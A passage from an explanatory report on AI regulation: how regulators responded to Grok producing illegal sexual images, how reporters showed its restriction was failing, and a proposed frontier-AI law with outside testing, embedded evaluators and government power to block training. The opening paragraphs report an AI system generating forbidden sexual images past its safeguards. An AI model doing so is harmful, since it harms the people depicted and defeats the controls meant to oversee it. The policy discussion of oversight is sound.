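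Regulators acted under laws on online platforms and sexual images. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12. It later said it couldn't investigate xAI over images made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. The European Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and on January 26 it opened a case on whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing illegal sexual images and to explain within five days what it had done. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access after the company promised further safeguards.

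In those first weeks, the authorities made demands and opened investigations, but reporters supplied the public evidence that the restriction was failing. They could do this because a forbidden image is easy to recognize. They would have learned almost nothing from a few dozen requests if the restriction had been hidden, like the one Anthropic planned for AI research.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law that would make much of this compulsory for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It might also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

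Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic could well benefit, because it already publishes long system cards and gives METR employee-like access, so new rules would require less change from it than from a rival that does neither. A testing requirement with high fixed costs would also burden smaller companies more, unless lawmakers exempted them with a revenue threshold like California's.

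But the power to block training would also bind Anthropic. In its June 12 statement, while its best models were going offline, the company had already said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Sacks defended the June order, which used a power at least as drastic as blocking training, without published criteria or test results. A statute could require the government to publish both, and could guarantee evaluators access to the serving system and logs as well as the model.
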